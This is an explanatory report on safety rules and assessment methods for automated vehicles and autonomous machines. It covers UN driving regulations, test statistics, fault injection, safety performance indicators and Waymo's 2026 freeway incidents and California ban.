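When a system requires constant driver supervision, separate UN rules leave responsibility with the driver. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the weakness of this arrangement is that drivers tend to trust a system more and supervise it less as it gets better. The Autopilot crashes illustrate the problem.

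### The newer UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for much broader rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task, with or without a person who can take over. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in this agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of the rules into its own law, but can give notice that it is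 unable to.

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests and pass marks. This description comes from a co-chair of the drafting group, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A vehicle that can't continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "safe state". The rules specify when it must do this, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. The robotaxis that stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan might therefore have reached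 an acceptable end state, if Baidu could have justified it in a safety case.

The rules still include a few numerical values. A May 2026 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to a table on fallback, the same figure as in Regulation 157. It also set the image recording period at 7 seconds before and after an event, which would have captured most of the Cruise car's 8.8 seconds.

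Handover to a person is covered in less detail. AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that a system that relies on a "fallback user" must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition.

Some governments already want more. In proposals from autumn 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group asked for several additions:

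- warnings that reach more than one sense and become stronger if the user doesn't respond
- the suspension of films and other distractions that the vehicle provides, as soon as a handover begins
- a switch to the mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover

Regulation 157 already has close equivalents of the first two, so the broader rules seem to have lost some of its useful detail.

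British officials raised a different gap, which is how a vehicle should behave when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo's cars waited in the street for answers from overloaded staff. A simple rule could, for example, require the manufacturer to state how long a vehicle may wait and what it does afterwards.

China told the drafting group in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the UN text, with additional and more detailed provisions. The United States is moving more slowly. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, which may cover remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

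### Machinery, medicine, aviation and industrial control

The EU Machinery Regulation fits the warehouse truck best. Like the directive it replaces, it requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. It also adds rules for autonomous mobile machines. If such a machine needs a supervisor, the supervisor must be able to stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, and must be alerted when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

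For the truck, this makes a lost radio link a reason to stop, which matters because the supervisor may not notice the loss. But the truck may then stop across a fire exit, and a network failure would stop all 20 trucks at once. The regulation also sets no response time for the supervisor, so a manufacturer still has to work out whether 5 seconds is fast enough.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on closed-loop devices, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, such as a pump that gives more fluid when blood pressure falls. The guidance recommends a fallback mode for when the device can't control the treatment reliably. It also advises manufacturers to consider whether staff will notice the change and know enough about the patient to take over. A common deadline for taking over would make little sense, because a patient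 may be safe for many minutes without extra fluid but not without a ventilator. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds advice on monitoring them after launch and on the information users need.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal covers assurance for learned components and how people work with them, in line with the aims of the AI Act. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so a general rule requiring every AI system to have a stop button would suit aviation poorly.

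In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on operational technology, the computers that control factories, power grids and waterworks. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to build in fail-safe mechanisms so that an AI failure doesn't disrupt the plant. A single time limit would again be hard to choose, since a power grid can become unstable within seconds while a tank may take hours to overflow.

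### Why some rules contain numbers

Regulation 157 can be exact because it covers one task on one kind of road. Its rule for cars that cut in shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a slower car moves into the lane ahead. If neither car changed its speed, they would collide after t seconds. The automated car must avoid the collision if

$$t > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the speed at which it is closing in, in metres per second. This corresponds to a car that takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or just under 12 metres. The rule also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so that the system had something to react to.

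By the same arithmetic, the loaded warehouse truck needs 3 metres to stop from 2 m/s, 1 metre while it reacts and 2 metres while it brakes. A regulator could require a loaded truck at this speed not to hit anybody who was in plain view at 3 metres or more. Testers could check this with a dummy and a tape measure. The rule would cover the detector, the monitor and the brakes together, and the manufacturer could decide which to improve.

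Legislators can't set a single numerical requirement, such as a maximum braking distance, for all systems under the AI Act, because the Act applies to recruitment software as well as safety components in machines. They could set different numbers for different products, but that is roughly what sector rules and technical standards are for.

Even Regulation 157 sets numerical limits only for situations that engineers can describe in advance, and it sets a general aim for the rest. The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, but only while the car is driving at up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds, it must apply strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. In many situations that the regulation doesn't specify, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

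### Fixed thresholds or a justified argument?

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, welcomes the safety case and much else in the new UN rules, but considers the comparison with a careful driver insufficient without objective criteria. This criticism is strong because the careful driver is hypothetical and can't be tested. British officials proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies this standard, and may choose between several approaches (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). Two companies could therefore both pass while using different definitions of a careful driver.

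A fixed threshold lets buyers compare products, gives small manufacturers a clear target, and makes it hard for a company to weaken the requirement when a launch is late. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it, but this doesn't show where the pass mark should be set.

The case against fixed thresholds is that a machine can meet them and still be dangerous. The Cruise car would have passed a rule requiring it to stop within 2 seconds of a collision, but it then dragged a woman for 6 metres. Manufacturers also tend to design for the test. If the law specified a standing pedestrian, they would have less reason to worry about a kneeling worker.

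A threshold also needs a quantity that separates safe from unsafe behaviour. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two candidates, using driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. These are respectable values, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on either measure would probably be false. Such indicators are better suited to helping a regulator choose what to investigate than to helping it decide who may drive.

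The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)). Performance-based requirements can still include numbers. For example, "stop before hitting a visible person 3 metres away" is a performance requirement with a number in it, whereas "fit a laser scanner" is prescriptive and has none.

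Regulators can therefore use different approaches for different situations. A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to dispute when speed and braking distance determine what is safe, as with the person in front of the truck. If the safe state depends on the surroundings, as at the fire exit, the manufacturer has to argue that its design is safe. That argument should include the manufacturer's own numbers, such as the longest time that a truck may block the exit, so that an inspector can check them.

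Under the present US system, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation, and asks for independent assessment. It also wants companies to report whether a vehicle asked a person to intervene, tried to reach a minimal risk condition or used remote assistance before an incident, along with the miles driven. Mileage is needed to compare fleets, because ten failed takeovers represent a higher failure rate in a fleet that drives fewer miles.

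## How do assessors test the three properties, and how much evidence is enough?

An assessor can examine a manufacturer's safety case, test the machine itself, or do both. Waymo's cars are the best-documented recent example, because outsiders have audited the company's safety case and a regulator has since found the cars unsafe on one kind of road.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to EVMagz, TÜV SÜD compared the safety case programme with an industry consortium's best practice and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for systems and software assurance. Such an audit mainly examines how a company builds and checks its argument, so a company can pass even if one of its claims about the cars is false. In April 2026, several of Waymo's cars drove into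 closed freeway construction zones.

A complete safety case contains too many claims for an assessor to test them all equally thoroughly. Aurora (2024), which develops driverless lorries, divided its safety case into 460 claims, of which 239 concern normal driving and only 45 concern faults and failures. Aurora says these fail-safe claims cover fault detection, mitigation and notification. If a lorry mistook a closed lane for an open one, the error would probably come under normal driving, because nothing in the lorry has broken. An assessor who tests only the fail-safe claims could therefore miss this error.

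### The steps of an assessment

No single test covers all three properties. The table sets out what an assessor of the warehouse truck could learn at each step.

| Step | Fail-safe behaviour | Hazard warning | Intervention by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and scenario list | Which failures need a safe state, and which state is safe where | Which hazards need a warning, and for whom | Who has to act, and how soon |
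| Fault injection | Whether the truck reaches that state, and how fast | Whether the fault sets off an alert | Whether the stop command still works |
| Simulation | Results in thousands of variations, including failures of the whole fleet | Lead time at different speeds and distances | How much time a person would have |
| Track and bench tests | Real braking distance with a real load | Real delay from camera to horn | Real delay from button to brakes |
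| Trials with operators | Whether people understand why the truck has stopped | Whether they notice and understand the alert | How often they act correctly and in time |
| Silent running | How often the truck would have stopped needlessly | False alarms at the real hazard rate | Nothing, because nobody sees the alerts |
| Monitoring in service | Stops that went wrong | Missed hazards and ignored warnings | Response times on ordinary days |

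In the hazard analysis, engineers ask what happens if each function acts too late, not at all or at the wrong moment. For example, a stop command could get lost, arrive three seconds late or reach the wrong truck. The engineers then turn each fault into scenarios by varying the conditions. Ten faults, five locations, four lighting conditions, three speeds and two loads give 1,200 combinations.

If that is too many, engineers can choose a smaller set in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once. In this example, the smaller set must have at least 50 scenarios, because there are 50 pairs of fault and location. But it may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a tall load and a narrow aisle.

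Next, the assessor has to set acceptance limits and justify them for this truck and this warehouse, since the draft ISO measures have no pass marks. The assessor should do this before the tests, because a manufacturer whose truck has already scored 91% can easily argue that 90% is enough.

### What a number of tests can prove

Suppose the truck stops safely in 45 of 50 malfunctions, a score of 90%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, the truck would make 45 or more safe stops in only about 2.5% of such tests. If it were 97%, 45 or fewer safe stops would be just as rare. The automatic stop could therefore fail in anywhere from about one in 30 malfunctions to more than one in five.

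A test series without any failures also leaves some doubt. If the truck fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, it gets through n tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. If the assessor allows one failure, the truck needs about 60% more tests to support the same claim.

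| Claim: the failure rate is below | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To confirm that the brakes fail on fewer than one demand in 500, testers need about 1,500 demands without a failure, which a machine on a test bench can produce overnight. Confirming a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours would take 3 million hours without a failure, or almost 26 years for twenty trucks running 16 hours a day, so functional safety engineers calculate such rates from the failure rates of individual parts.

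A short test can also be unfair to a good product. Suppose the assessor requires 59 tests without a failure to show that a safeguard works at least 95% of the time. A truck whose safeguard works 98% of the time would pass only about 30% of the time. If the assessor instead allowed up to four failures in 181 tests, the standard of proof would be the same, but this truck would pass about 70% of the time.

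The opposite problem arises if the manufacturer can repeat the test until the truck passes. A truck that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the series of 59, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such series. Assessors should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including any the manufacturer calls practice runs.

### Chosen scenarios and changing software

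These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble a random sample of the situations the truck will meet. Engineers usually choose the scenarios themselves, because a random hour in a warehouse may contain no hazards. The interval and the 1% limit then apply only to the chosen scenarios, which may be harder or easier than ordinary work.

Repeating tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose testers run 30 scenes ten times each and the truck never fails. If each scene would give the same result every time, the testers have only 30 independent results, not 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

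Software updates weaken the evidence further, since each update changes the product being tested. Suppose the manufacturer updates the truck every month, runs 25 new tests on each version, and sees no failures all year. The 25 tests of the current version, by themselves, support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 11%. To claim a rate below 1%, the manufacturer would have to count all 300 tests from the year, most of which examined older versions. Those older tests still provide some evidence if the update changed only the screen layout, but almost none if engineers retrained the detector.

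Rerunning all the old scenarios after each update shows whether the new version has lost an ability. Passing them is weaker evidence of general safety, because the engineers may have tuned the software to those scenarios. The assessor should keep a separate set hidden from the engineers, and replace any scenario in it that the engineers later use to fix a fault.

### Making the truck fail on purpose

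With fault injection, testers don't have to wait for a rare failure. On the truck, they could try the following, roughly from easy to difficult:

- Unplug the camera, which almost any self-test will detect.
- Freeze the last good image. Each frame looks normal, so the monitor has to notice that the picture no longer changes while the wheels are turning.
- Delay every radio message by three seconds, so that the link seems to work but the supervisor's stop command arrives too late.
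- Crash the monitor. The brakes should then close because its regular signal has stopped.
- Delete a person from the detector's output while leaving the image untouched.

The last test works on any version of the detector, whereas glare may make one version fail but not the next. Testers can so use it to compare the safeguards of two trucks even if one has a much better detector. However, it is not a fair test of a monitor that looks for glare, since the image contains none. It is better suited to a safeguard with its own sensor, such as a laser scanner. Testers still need difficult real images to find out how often the detector fails and whether the monitor detects the failures.

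The timing of the fault also matters. A truck may handle a dead camera well on a straight aisle but not halfway round a corner or while the supervisor is taking control. Testers should vary when they inject the fault, and sometimes inject a second one while the truck is responding to the first.

Simulation makes such variations easy to run. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its own software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about crashes that human drivers cause, but a collection of human crashes may contain few of the mistakes specific to software. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated cars and people behave.

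Testers check the simulation against track tests. If the real truck needs 3.4 metres to stop with a load and the simulated one needs only 3, the simulation will count some collisions as safe stops. Testers should correct the simulation and then compare it with new track tests, because it will fit the results they corrected it against.

### Trials with people and silent running

The ISO/IEC controllability specification covers functional tests of control, such as whether the stop command works, and non-functional tests, such as how quickly it works. It also covers validation, which for intervenability should involve the people who will be responsible for intervening.

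An overall success rate can look fairly precise but hide large differences between supervisors. Suppose ten supervisors each respond to 12 planted errors, and 96 of the 120 responses (80%) come in time. If eight supervisors always respond in time and two never do, the warehouse is well protected on most shifts but has no human protection on the rest. The assessor should report results for each person and shouldn't let the manufacturer choose the participants.

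In silent running, the new system runs alongside current practice without affecting it. The warehouse could put the monitor on trucks with human drivers and record when it would have warned or braked. Twenty trucks running 16 hours a day would produce 576,000 one-minute periods in a month. At one hazard per 1,000 periods, about 576 periods would contain a hazard, enough to estimate the share of hazards the monitor catches to within about two percentage points. Somebody would have to identify the hazards without relying on the monitor, because otherwise the hazards it missed could be left out of the count.

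Silent running is particularly useful for testing hospital alerts. Staff don't see the alerts, so they can't make a correct one look false by preventing the harm it warned of. This also means silent running can't show whether staff would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit. A hospital still needs a trial with visible alerts, ideally a randomised one.

### How protective layers combine

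Suppose the truck's automatic stop fails in 10% of hazards and the supervisor fails in 50%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 5% of hazards. But if the supervisor fails in every case in which the automatic stop does, both fail in 10%, and the supervisor adds no protection at all. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{automatic stop fails}) \times P(\text{person fails} \mid \text{automatic stop fails})$$

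The last factor is how often the supervisor fails in cases that the automatic stop has missed. The supervisor's overall failure rate of 50% could be a poor guide to this.

On this truck, the same monitor triggers the brakes and alerts the supervisor. Suppose that in 6 of every 100 hazards the monitor detects nothing, so the supervisor gets no alert and fails too. In another 4, the alert works but the automatic command doesn't reach the brakes, and the supervisor fails in half of these cases. Both layers then fail in 8% of hazards instead of 5%. This rate would be higher still if the supervisor trusted the automatic stop and watched less closely.

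Measuring this dependence takes many tests. The automatic stop failed in only five of 50 malfunctions. If the supervisor also failed in four of those five, the 95% interval for the supervisor's failure rate when the stop fails would run from 28% to more than 99%. The assessor could replay the five scenes to 20 supervisors and learn much more about supervisors in general, but there would still be only five scenes. It is therefore better to search for more scenes in which the automatic stop fails.

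A manufacturer can avoid the question by not counting the person as protection. Aurora says that its design doesn't allow remote driving, and that its lorries follow its assistants' advice only if they can do so safely. The automatic system then has to meet the whole safety target by itself, which is harder to achieve but easier to test.

### Limits tied to claims

After launch, the assessor needs to know whether the safety case is still true. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator combines a measurement with a limit and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the manufacturer has evidence that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

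The warehouse could use these indicators:

| Claim in the safety case | What the warehouse measures |
|---|---|
| The truck stops safely in at least 95% of camera failures | Safe stops in regular fault-injection tests |
| The supervisor responds within 7 seconds in at least 75% of cases | Response times to planted errors |
| No truck blocks a fire exit for more than 10 minutes | The longest blockage |
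| The supervisor catches at least half of the hazards that the automatic stop misses | The supervisor's results in those cases alone |

A single truck that blocks an exit for 40 minutes disproves the third claim, and the manufacturer then has to change the truck, the warehouse or the claim. An ordinary performance figure, such as deliveries per hour, can get worse without affecting any safety claim.

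A limit is harder to choose for claims about averages, because monthly counts vary by chance. If the safety case allows an average of one unsafe stop a month, and the trucks meet it exactly, about 2% of months will still have four or more. A limit of four would therefore cause few false alarms. But if the trucks' rate of unsafe stops doubled, they would reach that limit in only about 14% of months, so it makes sense to add a second limit for the total over a longer period.

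Developers already use the term "safety performance indicators". Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a section on them under continuous improvement, and Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) also refers to them. Outsiders need the limits as well as the measurements to judge a company's indicators.

### Field figures and how to game them

For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, meaning times when the automated mode switched off or a test driver took over. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains that it dropped the figure because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The count included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last second.

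The rules that took effect in April 2026 replace disengagement figures with more specific ones. These are harder to misinterpret, but a company can still improve them without making its cars safer.

| Figure | How it can improve without a safer car |
|---|---|
| Disengagements per mile | Test drivers wait longer before taking over, or the company chooses easier roads |
| Requests for remote assistance | The car stops asking when it is unsure |
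| System failures that make a driver take over | The company attributes more takeovers to caution |
| Immobilised vehicles | The car drives on when it should stay put |
| Hard braking | The car doesn't react to hazards at all |

The number of requests for remote assistance is an especially ambiguous measure. Waymo's cars should make fewer requests now that they can cross dark junctions without asking, but a lower number alone can't show whether the crossings became safer. A request doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. Better indicators would be the share of requests that led to a correct action in time and the share of difficult situations in which the car should have asked but didn't.

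The number of immobilised vehicles also depends on how "immobilised" is defined. California's definition refers to manual intervention, such as a person getting in and driving the car away. It may therefore cover the at least 63 cars that people retrieved manually during the power failure, but not most of the nearly 1,600 stoppages that lasted two minutes or more.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must report under each type of permit. For driverless cars in commercial service, the regular reports cover collisions, immobilisations and miles driven. Companies must report hard braking only during testing. If a driverless car in service enters a closed lane, hits nothing and drives out again, the company doesn't have to include it in any regular report. Since July 2026, police officers can issue notices, which the company must pass on within 72 hours,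 but only for violations they see.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 95%, or about three instead of 58. Even with so few serious crashes, chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% if the human figure is right.

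The record is less conclusive about deaths alone. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for road deaths.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that other companies don't volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

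That same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The account of events up to June comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, NHTSA.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
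| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| June | Waymo updates the software and starts to resume freeway driving on the 25th. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

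Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. They were part of what the DMV called "recurrent incursions", which earlier fixes had not stopped. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

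Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent fix. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November. A second recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed.

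The good record and the ban are compatible, because the 82% figure covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there for a comparison. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries, so a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone has no effect on it. It combines all software versions since the service began, and Waymo says the figure is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

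Including the incursions would hardly have changed the figure. Even if each of the 24 incidents in the table had injured somebody, adding them to Waymo's 183 crashes would have reduced its advantage only from 82% to 80%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore hide a failure that makes one situation very dangerous. An indicator for closed lanes, with a limit close to zero, would have revealed the problem in April.

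The June update shows how protective layers can share a weakness. It improved the recognition of construction zones, made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and enabled more remote assistance after a car had entered. But a car that doesn't recognise the construction zone won't slow down, and it may not request remote assistance. Warning signals from the workers' equipment or a live list of closures from the road authority would depend less on the car's own recognition. The update also included operational changes for closures planned in advance, but a list can't cover closures that nobody has entered.

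California's response seems proportionate. The DMV restricted service on the roads where the evidence was bad and let it continue on surface streets, where the evidence was good. The April rules allow such targeted restrictions, including limits on fleet size, speed and operating weather conditions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A complete ban would probably have moved many trips to human drivers, who have more crashes.

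### How much is enough?

Before the DMV reopens the freeways, it wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect new evidence without relying on the software alone. To count failures fairly, it should include every closure the car would have entered if the specialist had not intervened.

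How many closures the cars need to pass depends on how many they will meet later. If they pass 300 without an error, they could still enter up to 1% of closures. A fleet that meets 1,000 closures a month could then expect up to ten incursions a month, which is about the rate that led to the ban. In general, the number of tests without a failure should be at least

$$n \approx 3 \times \frac{\text{number of times the fleet will meet the hazard}}{\text{number of failures that would be acceptable}}$$

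so a fleet that doubles in size needs twice as much evidence to keep the expected number of failures below the same limit. To support fewer than one incursion a month at 1,000 closures, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 without an error, all with the same software.

The warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. If low sun blinds each of its 20 trucks on 200 mornings a year, the safeguards have to work 4,000 times a year. To support a claim of no more than one unsafe outcome in ten years, testers would need about 120,000 independent tests without a failure, and they would have to start again after every major update. Blocking the sun with a blind over the loading door would be much easier than running these tests.
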